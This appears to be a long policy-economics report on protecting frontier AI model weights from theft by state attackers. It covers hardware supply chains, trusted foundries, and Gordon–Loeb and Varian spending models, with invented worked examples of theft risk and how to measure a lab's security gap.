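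A lab can make some fixes without new chips or the chip maker's cooperation. It can combine many small operations into larger programs, verify that these don't leak the weights, and let the accelerators run nothing else, though this takes work from its own engineers and makes the system less flexible. A 2024 research design builds better protection into the accelerator itself. It doesn't require trusting the host's processor, and it checks that operations run in an approved order. The design was for Huawei's Ascend chips, which an American lab is unlikely to buy, but other chip makers could adopt the idea.

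### When a second supplier helps

The draft recommends diverse suppliers where possible. How much that helps depends on how the lab connects the parts. In the draft's design, traffic between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so an attacker has to defeat both. If each maker has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1%.

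For accelerators, a second supplier adds a risk of theft, because each group of chips holds a usable copy of the weights. If a lab runs the same model on two makers' chips, an attacker needs a way to steal the weights through only one of them. If each maker independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%. A second supplier would still protect the lab against a shortage and could help detect sabotage, because the lab could repeat some calculations on the other maker's chips. But Nvidia's and Google's accelerators both depend on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, so buying from both would not protect a lab from an attacker inside TSMC.

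### Cables, pumps and management controllers

Accelerators are only part of what goes into a data centre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. It describes parts from China as especially risky but does not treat parts from elsewhere as safe. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented radios in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. A similar radio in a data centre's power equipment could let an attacker bypass the network's defences.

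Private spending works fairly well for securing simpler parts, such as cables and pumps. They are much easier to inspect than an accelerator with more than 200 billion transistors, and a lab can often pay more to buy them from another country. Choosing safer parts before construction is also much cheaper than replacing thousands of unsafe ones afterwards.

Management controllers are more worrying. These small computers on server boards let administrators restart machines and update their firmware remotely, even when the servers are off. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attack on this layer could spread across a whole cluster. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own hackers found 18 flaws in controller firmware and turned them into nine working attacks. Such work needs skilled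 people but no special powers. A lab can also use open-source firmware that its engineers have checked, although this doesn't remove a malicious circuit in the hardware.

### What the state can add

Buyers can inspect a product and still not know who controls the company that made it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Many customers had their own intelligence services and still kept buying for decades. American agencies might know that a supplier has a hidden owner or that a foreign service has recruited one of its engineers, but Crypto AG shows that governments can miss such things too.

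Nevo proposes a supply-chain map covering individual components, the routes they travel and the places where someone could open them. The government could then publish a list of trusted suppliers and keep a reserve of critical parts. A lab can require its own suppliers to disclose much of the information for the map, but a small subcontractor in another country may refuse. Most companies also cannot get some of the technology, including the anti-tamper methods in Nevo's plan and the NSA's certified network encryptors. Thiergart and colleagues say only the government and its contractors can get the encryptors, so their draft relies on commercial ones instead and leaves open whether they are good enough.

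Customs officers' power to open shipments at the border without a warrant adds little, because a lab can already open its own boxes. Bans on risky parts could do more. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that agencies are banning some foreign-made data-centre equipment. IAPS suggests that the Commerce Department discourage Chinese components at home through import rules, and abroad through the licences that foreign data centres need for American chips. Since a lab can refuse such parts without any law, a ban would help mainly by giving other manufacturers enough customers to justify building an alternative.

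### The trusted foundries

The Pentagon has tried since 2004 to create a supply of chips it can trust. According to *Trusted Supplier Program*, the Defense Microelectronics Activity's official description, the scheme covers design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. Military programmes must use accredited suppliers for chips custom-designed or tailored for a particular military purpose. Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use the scheme only when working for the government.

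Even a lab with access could not get a frontier accelerator this way. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) counts about 80 accredited facilities, only 16 of which fabricate chips. The most advanced, at GlobalFoundries, uses a 12-nanometre process, whereas Blackwell is made with a process that TSMC places in its 4-nanometre class. The programme supplied only about 2% of the Pentagon's chips, and in 2020 a senior defence official said that this way of buying custom chips had failed. It could still be useful for simpler parts that don't need the newest transistors, such as the device that limits how fast data can leave a lab's network.

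The government has since turned to Intel's advanced 18A process. ExecutiveBiz reports that Intel has completed a programme for defence prototypes, and that a second, Secure Enclave, is meant to supply the government in production quantities. Chew (2026), an Intel vice-president with an interest in finding customers, writes that commercial firms can also make prototypes on 18A in secure conditions. A lab would have to adapt its accelerator to Intel's process, which would take years. The lab would still depend on Intel's staff and suppliers, though the FBI could investigate them more easily than a factory in Taiwan.

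### Buying power and its limits

Hardware may be the part of the protection gap that private money can do most to close. The National Academies found that the Pentagon has little influence over chip makers because it buys in small quantities. AI labs place much larger orders. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's accelerators, worth tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI said it was designing its own accelerators with Broadcom. By comparison, a contract that the Pentagon's microelectronics agency put out to tender in July 2026 is worth at most $500 million, according to GovCon Wire. A lab that designs its own chip can choose the chip's security features and exclude lookalike cells if it starts early enough.

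But a large order doesn't always give the buyer control. FAI points out that the small number of AI hardware vendors weakens its position. While chips are scarce, a customer that delays an order to demand better tamper protection may lose its place to a rival that doesn't.

There are even fewer places to make the chips. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's contract chip-making at more than 78%. Tung is a Taiwanese government representative and has reason to stress the island's importance, but *American Affairs* reports that in 2024 even Intel sent its most complex chips to Taiwan's TSMC, and that outside foundries made roughly 30% of the silicon in Intel's products.

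The US government can't quickly supply an alternative either, so the argument that only the state can provide what the labs lack fails for chip fabrication. According to GAO, which audits federal spending, the official aim is to raise the American share of leading-edge logic chip production from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. The first advanced plant in that programme, in Arizona, was complete by June 2025. For now the government depends on many of the same foreign factories as the labs. The National Academies concluded that as long as foreign companies lead, the Pentagon "cannot have both" trusted manufacture and the most advanced technology in one chip.

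A lab can depend less on the chip factory by limiting what a tampered chip could do. An attacker with a backdoor in an accelerator still has to get the weights out of the building. That would be very difficult on an isolated network with a strict limit on outgoing data, unless the attacker also had an accomplice or a second tampered device. These limits are a good substitute for a trusted chip in preventing model theft, and a lab can put them in place itself.

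Cutting off a chip's outside communication does little to stop an attacker who wants to spoil the model, because the chip can make wrong calculations without contacting anyone. Comparing results with another maker's chips would help, but different chips round numbers slightly differently, so engineers would expect small disagreements and might not recognise a deliberate one.

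## How the gap is put in dollars, and what the figures leave out

Security competes for money with chips, salaries and a lab's other expenses, so people who want labs to spend more on it usually need a dollar figure. That figure is the spending gap, which is needed spending minus actual spending. An analyst can estimate it by comparing security spending with the lab's whole budget, adding up the cost of a higher security level, calculating how much spending a possible loss would justify, or comparing the lab's budget with the attacker's. All four methods have trouble accounting for things that no lab can buy.

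### Security as a share of the budget

The best public figure for a lab's security effort dates back to May 2024, when Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reported that around 8% of the company's employees were working on "security-adjacent areas", a share it expected to grow. The term is vague, and because the work was meant to stop non-state attackers, Anthropic did not present 8% as enough against a state.

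Security's share of staff differs from its share of spending, because a frontier lab spends more on computers than on people. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, a summary of the filing for Anthropic's 2026 share sale, lists operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. It has no separate line for security. If the other $5.32 billion had all gone on staff, and 8% of it on security staff, security would have cost about $430 million, or 3.4% of the total. Security equipment would add to that, so this is only a rough guide.

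Calculating the gap also requires a spending target. Ladish, the former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in 2024 that protecting weights from states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A third of Anthropic's 2025 expenses is $4.2 billion, which would make the spending gap about $3.8 billion.

But the target rises and falls with the lab's computing bill. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it spent about $34.5 billion, a third of which is $11.5 billion. Renting more chips doesn't make Chinese intelligence stronger, and it probably doesn't raise the cost of vetting a researcher.

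Help that only a government can give hardly affects this measure, because it adds little to a lab's spending. A warning from the FBI might take up an afternoon of the security chief's time, and an engineer with a clearance earns about the same as one without. If a lab gets no such help, the share understates the gap, because the lab could reach the spending target and still know nothing about who was recruiting its staff. If the government started vetting researchers for free, the lab might cancel some of its own checks. Its spending would then fall and the measured gap would grow, even though its security had improved.

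### The cost of reaching SL4 or SL5

The most concrete public figure for SL5 is the Institute for Progress's "tens of billions of dollars" for a set of data centres. For SL4, Gekker and colleagues estimate a time rather than a cost, two to three years with private money. Neither estimate is close to an itemised budget.

The gap is hard to put in dollars partly because "reaching SL5" can mean either being ready to operate at that level of security or actually operating at it. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to make the switch within six months of choosing to. To be ready, a lab has to pay early for sites and hardware that it can't add later. Operating at SL5 has further costs, and the largest may be slower research. Anthropic's spending in 2026 was about $46 billion a year. If security made all the work this paid for 10% less productive, the loss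 would be about $4.6 billion a year, and none of it would appear in the accounts as security spending.

Some of the draft standard's rules have costs that nobody can yet estimate. Machines that hold the weights must be in a single facility, behind a limit on outgoing data, and staff must carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make training one model across several data centres infeasible. A lab would then need one much bigger site, or a new training method that works with daily deliveries of drives. The draft also requires labs to screen outside data for hidden attacks. Labs can budget for research into this, but they can't know what reliable detection will cost, because the draft says it still needs research breakthroughs.

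A cost estimate that leaves out the inputs only a state can supply is too low. An estimate that instead includes the cost of private substitutes, such as the draft's disclosure form and commercial encryptors, looks complete, but if the substitutes aren't good enough, it gives the cost of a lower level of protection. If SL5 means actually holding off a top-priority state operation, and one necessary input is not for sale, no amount of money is enough and the spending gap is undefined.

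The same method can overstate the cost to the country. A lab that can't search the intelligence agencies' files may spend millions of dollars a year watching a few dozen people with access to its weights. An agency might settle some of the same doubts about those people with a quick search.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required protection against state-level thieves before AI could dramatically speed up AI research, and described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The company has since replaced that policy with one it says it can't follow in full unless its rivals do too. Any estimate of what SL5 would cost a lab on its own still assumes, as the earlier policy seemed to, that money is enough.

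### What a possible loss would justify

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. It uses four quantities:

- *L* is what the firm would lose if an attack succeeded;
- *v* is the chance of that happening if the firm spends nothing more on security;
- *z* is the extra spending;
- *S(z)* is the chance that remains after the extra spending.

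The expected loss without extra spending is *vL*. The net benefit of spending *z* is (*v* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*, or the expected loss avoided minus the amount spent. A firm should keep spending until its last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of *S(z)*, the right amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37% (e is about 2.718). A simple case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose each extra *c* dollars of spending removes 63% of the remaining risk, so that *S(z)* = *v*e^(−*z*/*c*). The best amount to spend is then *c* × ln(*vL*/*c*). As a share of the expected loss *vL*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *vL*/*c*. The share is largest when *x* equals e, where it is 1/e. It is smaller when security works better than that, because the firm needs less of it, and also when security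 works worse, because much of it isn't worth buying.

This result depends on the shape of *S(z)*, though it is often quoted as a general rule. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed cases in which a firm should spend half its expected loss, and, with slightly looser assumptions, nearly all of it. Protection against a state may be one of these cases, since a partly built isolated network may be little better than none. Suppose a lab expects to lose $10 billion, an isolated site costing $8 billion would remove nearly all the risk, and anything cheaper would achieve nothing. The lab should then spend the $8 billion, which is 80% of its expected loss.

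The model produces a spending gap when a theft would cost society more than it would cost the firm. A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, and a better model may replace the stolen one within a year, so the lab's loss could be modest. Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, which for Anthropic was about $1.5 trillion at its share sale in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a stolen model contributed to such a catastrophe, nearly all the loss would fall on other people.

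A hypothetical lab has a 40% chance of having its weights stolen over some period. The theft would cost the lab $20 billion and society $200 billion, including the lab's own loss. Each extra $2 billion of security removes 63% of the remaining risk. Without extra security, the lab's expected loss is $8 billion, and it does best by spending $2.8 billion, which would cut the chance of theft to 10%. Society's expected loss is $80 billion, and the best amount for society is $7.4 billion, which would cut the chance to 1%. The spending gap is therefore $4.6 billion.

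Now suppose 8 percentage points of the risk come from threats private spending can't reduce, such as a recruited researcher whom only an intelligence service could identify. Spending works as before on the other 32 points.

| | Spending can reduce all the risk | Spending can't touch 8 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending for the lab | $2.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Best spending for society | $7.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
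| Spending gap | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Chance of theft once the gap is closed | 1% | 9% |
| Society's expected loss once the gap is closed | $2 billion | $18 billion |

The spending gap is the same in both columns because it depends only on how much more society would lose than the lab and on how well spending reduces the risks it can affect. But closing the gap in the second column leaves society with nine times the expected loss of the first. The 8 points also make security look like a slightly worse investment, so both the lab and society should spend less on it. An analyst who used this model to measure the protection gap would understate it, perhaps badly, and couldn't detect the mistake from the result.

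The numbers in the example are invented. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a state steals a given lab's weights, let alone how quickly $1 billion would reduce it. The model also assumes the attacker's methods are fixed, but a state that finds one route blocked will try another. And it gives a small chance of an enormous loss the same weight as a guaranteed smaller loss with the same expected value, which many people would reject when the enormous loss might be a catastrophe.

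A firm might also care about more than its own losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects. The founders were to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors would struggle to stop them from spending more than profit alone would justify. This could narrow the spending gap, but it would not give Anthropic any new power over foreign spies.

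Regulation could also narrow the gap. Mitch and colleagues studied security regimes in other industries, set up by bodies that thought market forces were not enough. These regimes try to change what firms gain and lose by investing in security. In the example, a penalty alone would have to be $180 billion per theft to make the lab choose society's level of spending. That is 12% of Anthropic's value at its share sale, so a rule requiring certain measures is more realistic.

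### The lab's budget against the attacker's

SL5 is meant to withstand an operation costing up to $1 billion. According to SmartAsset, Anthropic held $131.85 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, enough to pay for 131 such operations. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced it had received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering, before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. That would bring the total to nearly $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since September.

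The attacker's $1 billion doesn't include the access, software flaws and legal cover that the state already has, some of which the lab can't buy at any price. With these left out, the protection gap seems to have vanished, or even to have become a surplus.

The comparison also sets all of the lab's money against money the attacker spends only on attacks. It would be fairer to compare the attacker's budget with the lab's security budget. Spread over four years, the attacker's $1 billion is $250 million a year, less than the $430 million Anthropic might have spent on security staff in 2025. Even so, outside reviewers rated Anthropic at SL3 or just below in December 2026.

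The ratio between a lab's budget and an attacker's does not measure the protection gap, because there is no ratio at which a lab becomes safe. It may overstate the gap for a smaller lab with good defences, since an isolated network can make much of the attacker's spending useless. It understates the gap for a rich lab with poor defences.

### Whether Anthropic is short of money

Few companies have ever had as much cash as Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At 4% interest, its September holdings would earn about $5.3 billion a year. That is more than a third of its total 2025 spending, so the interest would have covered Ladish's guess for that year.

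Anthropic has promised much of this money to others, so a cautious finance director would not treat it as spare. In November it reported about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. The $131 billion in cash it held in September would cover about a seventh of that. An earlier version of the filing put the total at $895.4 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes that version's statement that "substantially all" of this was for computing and infrastructure, over about two decades. Mills adds that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that a default on one could trigger defaults on others.

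A security programme costing $30 billion would take about 12% of the cash Anthropic had after its share sale, or add about 3% to its commitments. That would be painful, but the company could pay it. If it doesn't, the more likely reasons are that it prefers to spend the money on computing or can't spend that much on security quickly.

Some evidence supports the second reason. Anthropic's cash grew more than sixfold between the end of 2025 and September 2026, yet its security stayed at about SL3. This is a weak test, because $65 billion of the money came from a funding round announced only in May, and a secure building takes longer than that to finish. But when Anthropic wanted better security fast, it moved engineers from other work and later put off training a model. A company held back mainly by money would have had less reason to do either once it had the cash.

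There may also be little time left. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in the November filing that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's 2025 policy required protection against state-level thieves at a similar point. No amount of money spent in November could have finished an SL5 site by the end of the year.

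Raising money can even make it harder for a lab to get a facility clearance, which only the state can grant, because large foreign holdings can complicate the process. GIC, which invests for the government of Singapore, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC's stake may well be below the 5% at which a company must report it, and Singapore is friendly to the United States, so the investment is unlikely to keep Anthropic from getting a clearance. A lab that relied more heavily on foreign investors could face a longer security review.

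Anthropic is also unusual. A smaller company that trains advanced models might be unable to afford SL4, and the spending gap would then be a real obstacle.

### What the government pays for secrecy

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, estimated that federal agencies spent about $18 billion classifying and protecting secrets in fiscal 2017, the last year with a detailed official count. The largest item was protecting classified computer systems, and the total also covered vetting, guards, secure buildings and training. The office separately estimated, from a sample of contractors, that industry spent somewhat more than $1 billion a year protecting the government's secrets. Contractors can usually charge these costs to their government contracts, so taxpayers pay for most of that as well.

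An analyst might try to use these accounts to price what labs lack. Roughly four million people were eligible to see classified information, so $18 billion comes to about $4,500 a person each year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most background checks, has in recent years charged other federal agencies between $5,000 and $6,000 for the investigation behind a Top Secret clearance. At $5,500 each, checks on 2,000 lab employees would cost $11 million, about what Anthropic spent every two hours in 2026.

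But a lab can't buy from the agency. The agency's prices are for federal customers, and the government normally pays for cleared contractors' staff. A lab can't buy a facility clearance either, because it needs a sponsor to get one. Offering more than the listed price would not help, and offering an official money privately would be bribery.

These figures also leave out most of what makes a clearance valuable. The $18 billion was spent on protecting secrets and excludes intelligence work, which produces the files that might expose a recruited researcher. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in fiscal 2024, including military intelligence. Anthropic had more cash than that in September 2026, but it could not have used the money to set up an equivalent service, because much of that work would be a crime if a company did it.

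The average cost is also a poor guide to what it would cost the government to help one more lab. The agencies have already built the files, so searching them for another 2,000 names might cost very little. Warning a lab about a planned attack might take an analyst a day, or it might expose a source that took ten years to recruit. That possible loss is a large part of the burden of helping, and it does not appear in the published accounts.

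## How to measure a gap that is only partly about money

The right measure of a lab's protection gap depends on how private spending combines with the inputs that only a state can supply. If money could make up for anything else a lab lacked, a dollar figure would be a good measure. A lab that couldn't get the government to vet its staff, for example, would spend more on watching them. Otherwise, two labs with the same spending gap may face very different levels of danger.

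### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. Vetting and access controls are partly substitutes. A lab that requires two people to approve every operation on the weights loses less if it hires a spy, so it gains less from vetting that would have caught him. A secret warning and a good security team are complements. In 2015 the FBI warned the Democratic National Committee, which had nobody ready to act on the warning.

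The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares shared protection to a city wall. If the city's safety depends on the total work its builders put in, one builder can make up for another's laziness. If it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point, nobody can. The second case, applied to an AI lab, gives the most extreme form of the argument that labs need the state:

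protection = min(money, state inputs)

One way to use this formula is to rate each input by the security level it would support if the other were perfect. A lab with SL5 spending and SL3 state inputs is then at SL3. It would stay at SL3 if it spent another $10 billion or cut its security budget to what SL3 requires.

Varian also works out what two self-interested parties would do under this rule. Neither gains by exceeding the other's effort, so each will at most match it. Many outcomes are then stable, including one in which each does nothing because the other does nothing. If one party moves first and the other can see what it did, only the best of these outcomes remains. Varian's parties supply the same kind of effort, so they are only a rough model of a lab and a government. But if a lab and a government did behave this way, the lab's low spending might partly be a response to the lack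 of government help, and a government that committed first could get the lab to spend more.

The extreme case does not fit real labs. IFP says that each action in its plan for SL5 would improve security even if nobody did the others. For example, a lab that blocks unapproved software keeps out more criminals even if nobody has checked its engineers' names against the intelligence agencies' files.

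A lab's reaction to government help would not reveal much about how that help combines with the lab's own spending. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that share what they know about attacks. Each firm then spends less on security, but its protection may rise or fall, depending on how easily the other firm's spending can replace its own.

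Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find the opposite reaction. In their model, when one firm shares or invests more, its competitor does too, partly because better security attracts customers. They call sharing and investment "strategic complements", but the term describes how competitors respond to each other, not how two inputs combine inside one firm. Both models are about firms helping each other, and government help might work differently. Still, they suggest that a lab's spending could rise or fall if the government began to share more, so an analyst couldn't tell from spending alone whether the lab had become safer.

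### Five ways into a hypothetical lab

Suppose a hostile state tries five ways of stealing a lab's weights. Each succeeds or fails independently, and one success is enough. Money can improve the lab's defences against the first three, and government inputs can improve them against the last two. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | No extra defences | Money only | State inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
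| Breaking in through the network | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Breaking into the building | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Tampering with hardware | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Recruiting an insider | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| A technique unknown to the lab | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 65.9% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 28.4% |

The lab keeps its weights only if all five attempts fail. Without extra defences, the chance of that is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 34.1%, which leaves a 65.9% chance of theft.

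Spending reduces the risk to 46.6%, and more spending could reduce it to 36.3% at best, because the last two routes would stay open even if the first three became impossible. The lab could therefore have no spending gap and still lose the weights more than a third of the time.

Private spending also reduces the risk more when the state helps, by nearly 26 percentage points with state inputs in place compared with about 19 without them. Closing the network route achieves nothing in cases where a recruited insider would have taken the weights anyway, and state help makes those cases rarer. State inputs likewise reduce the risk by about 12 points at an undefended lab but by 18 at one that has already spent the money.

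A lack of government help can reduce what a lab is willing to pay for security. Suppose a theft would cost the lab itself $20 billion, and the defences that money can buy cost $4.5 billion. Without government help, those defences would save the lab $3.9 billion on average, so a company that cared only about profit would refuse to buy them. With government help, they would save it $5.2 billion, so the same company would buy them. An observer who saw the refusal might conclude that the lab was merely unwilling to pay, when the lack of government help had made the defences a bad purchase.

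The same numbers give more than one correct answer to how much of the gap is about money, depending on whether money or state inputs are counted first. Together, the two reduce the risk by 37.5 points. Money accounts for about half of that reduction if it is counted first, and more than two thirds if it is counted after the state inputs.

The example understates what private spending can do because it assumes that money does nothing about insiders. A lab can buy monitoring and divide up access, and if these measures cut the insider's chance to 15%, the risk with money alone would be 39.5% and the floor would drop to 27.8%. The floor depends mostly on how good the private substitutes are, which is also what people disagree about.

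### How the routes overlap

The results depend a good deal on the assumption that the attempts are independent. A failed attempt could alert the lab, so an attacker might have only one chance and would then pick the route most likely to succeed. At the opposite extreme, at most one route would work in any given case, so the total risk is the sum of the routes' individual risks.

| Defences | All five tried, independent | Best route only | No two would both work |
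|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 30% | 95% |
| Money only | 46.6% | 25% | 57% |
| State inputs only | 54.2% | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 28.4% | 10% | 32% |

If the attacker picks the best route, money alone gains only five points, because he switches from the network to an insider. State inputs alone gain nothing, because he was already using the network. Together they gain 20 points. This is close to Varian's example of a wall, whose protection depends only on its lowest section.

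Strongly correlated routes give similar results. If success depends only on the attacker's skill, anyone who can succeed by a hard route can also succeed by an easier one, so trying all five is no better than trying the easiest. In the last column there is no overlap, and money gains 38 points with or without the state, so the two are neither substitutes nor complements. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, so a single dollar figure is less misleading about some attackers than about others.

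A lab's defences can also look better than they are if an estimate ignores how their failures are correlated. The 5% chance of a network theft might depend on a limit on outgoing data that an administrator can switch off. If a foreign service recruits that administrator, the limit can be removed and the chance of theft rises above 5%. An engineer who tests the network without considering the staff would miss this.

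The example also assumes that the attacker's effort doesn't change. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to the value of winning, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A modest improvement in a lab's position could therefore end the attack or change very little, depending on how close the two sides were. But the model treats each side's effort as one quantity, so it can't show whether a losing defender lacked money or something else.

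### A separate entry for each element

An analyst could describe each part of the gap separately instead of adding up unlike things. The five areas in Nevo's plan (hardware, software, people, facilities and joint operations) would be a reasonable start. For each area, the analyst would record what a lab has, what it needs and who could supply the difference. Under people, the analyst might write that the lab monitors everyone with access to its weights but cannot check those people against intelligence files.

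The weakness is that a list doesn't rank anything. Suppose one lab scores 4 out of 5 in four areas and 1 in the last, while another scores 3 in all five. The first has the higher average, 3.4 against 3, but the second has the higher minimum, 3 against 1. Anyone who turns the list into a score has to decide whether the areas are substitutes, as averaging assumes, or complements, as taking the minimum assumes, and the list was meant to avoid that question. RAND's levels are close to a minimum, because a lab that lacks one measure on the SL4 list hasn't met the SL4 benchmark, however good the rest of its security is.

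The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues specifies 43 controls that labs need to plan years in advance. It doesn't sort them by obstacle, but its notes on each control give enough information to try doing so roughly.

| What is mainly missing | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Money and the lab's own effort | 27 | Double-door entrances, a second person's approval, a limit on outgoing data |
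| Time, because chip makers have to design the feature in | 9 | Memory isolation, encrypted links between chips, tamper protection |
| Research | 4 | Detecting poisoned data, stopping harmless-looking operations from combining into a leak |
| The state | 3 | Deep vetting of staff, trusted chip foundries, NSA-certified encryptors |

These totals depend on how strictly the draft is read. It says the foundries and the encryptors "could be useful" or "may be preferable", so on a strict reading the state is missing from only one control, staff vetting. On a loose reading it is missing from six, because vetting also determines who can be trusted to approve operations on the weights, enter secure areas without an escort and develop components outside the lab.

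Counting also treats every control as equally important. Removing webcams from a secure room counts as much as finding out whether the person who guards the weights works for a foreign intelligence service. The draft is written for labs, so it mostly lists what labs can do. None of the 43 controls covers secret warnings about attackers or tests by government hackers. Many more controls are planned, drawn from existing government standards. If most of these are things labs can buy, the state's share of the list will shrink without any lab becoming safer.

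Sorting still helps decide what to do next. A finance director can act on the first row of the table. The second row shows which conversations with chip makers can't be put off. The finance director can do little about the third row except fund researchers and wait.

### Years instead of dollars

A lab could also measure its gap by the time needed to close it, as Gekker and colleagues do for each security level. A lab that has built its secure site might be months from SL5, while one that has only the money might be years away.

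Measuring the gap in years can account for obstacles that a dollar figure leaves out, such as a chip's design cycle or a law that Congress hasn't passed. Unlike a dollar figure, it also lets a lab compare its security schedule with its research schedule. If a lab expects to automate its research in 2028 and to reach SL5 in 2031, it will be exposed for three years, and it can try to shorten that period by reaching SL5 sooner or automating later.

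But a gap measured in years depends on the slowest item. Suppose a lab starts three projects at once: a building that takes three years, chips that take four and a new vetting law that takes five. It will be ready in five years. If it pays extra to finish the building in two, it will still be ready in five, so a measure in years doesn't reflect that progress.

Estimates of time are also very uncertain. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms that expect it to take between 18 months and four years to develop a device that can resist tampering by a state. People have some experience of forecasting engineering problems like this one. Nobody can give a comparable range for when officials might agree to open their files to a company, and if they never agree, labs will never reach SL5.

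### Letting government hackers try

All these measures count what goes into a lab's security, while an attack test shows how well that security works. Gekker and colleagues, like Nevo, want government hackers to do the testing, because commercial testers can't fully imitate the most capable states. To save years of preparation, the testers could start with advantages that a state might have acquired, such as an employee's login, access to the building, detailed knowledge of the lab's systems or a foothold that stands in for an unknown software flaw.

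If the testers reached the weights, the result would be hard to dispute, and it would show which defence had failed and so whether the lab needed money or something else. Failing to reach them would be much weaker evidence that the weights were secure. If testers failed in ten independent tests, their true chance of success in each could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard. Showing that it was below 1% would take 299 failures in a row. At one test every quarter, as Nevo proposes, that would take about 75 years, and the lab would have changed completely long before then.

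A test that starts with an employee's login measures how much damage a recruited employee could do, but not how likely a foreign service is to recruit one. In the worked example, the 25% chance of theft through an insider might be the product of a 50% chance that the service recruits someone suitable and a 50% chance that this person then gets the weights out. Testers could estimate the second figure, but they couldn't safely blackmail real employees to estimate the first.

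The conditions of a test matter as much as its result. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies often give testers too few people and forbid the most damaging kinds of attack, then take false comfort from the outcome. They want clear rules on testers' resources and permissions, deadlines for fixing flaws (two weeks for an urgent one, for example), and a second test to confirm the repairs. They also suggest continuous testing, modeled on American nuclear plants, where at least two government inspectors work full time at each site with an operating reactor.

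Nobody has yet shown that such assessments work for AI labs. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether labs that do well go on to have fewer break-ins. For state attacks, the second question may take a long time to answer, because the best attacks leave no sign. The assessments would probably also be secret, since a published list of a lab's weaknesses would help the next attacker. Only the government can make these assessments, and if only a few officials and executives can read them, they won't be much use to investors and legislators who want to compare labs.

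### What the help would cost the government

An analyst who wants to measure everything in dollars could estimate the government's cost of supplying each state input and add it to what the lab would have to spend. The total would estimate what better protection costs the country. It would be more complete than the lab's own budget, and Congress could use it to decide how much money the agencies need.

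However, cost is a poor measure of how much is missing. At the government's prices, background investigations for 2,000 employees would cost about $11 million. In the worked example, state inputs reduce the risk by 18 percentage points once the lab has spent its own money. If a theft would cost society $200 billion, that reduction is worth about $36 billion. An analyst who entered $11 million in the accounts would make one of the most valuable parts of the lab's protection look negligible.

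The accounts could instead record the value of the government's help, but that value depends on guesses about the chance and cost of theft, and on what the lab has already bought. Some losses to the government, such as the loss of a secret source, have no obvious price, so an analyst must either guess at one or leave them out and understate the cost of the help.

### The defence of a plain dollar figure

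The ordinary spending gap is useful because it can measure part of a lab's shortfall correctly even when it gets the total wrong. If a lab needs $3 billion a year of protection that is for sale and spends $1 billion, it is at least $2 billion short. It may lack other things too, but adding them would not remove the $2 billion shortfall. The figure is therefore a lower bound on what is missing, and people can accept it whether or not they think labs need the state.

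This works only if the lab would need the same purchases with the state's help as without it. Suppose $400 million of the $3 billion is for private checks and extra monitoring that government vetting would make unnecessary. With that vetting, the lab would need only $2.6 billion, so the safe lower bound is $1.6 billion. The lower bound should therefore exclude anything the lab would buy only as a substitute for the state's help.

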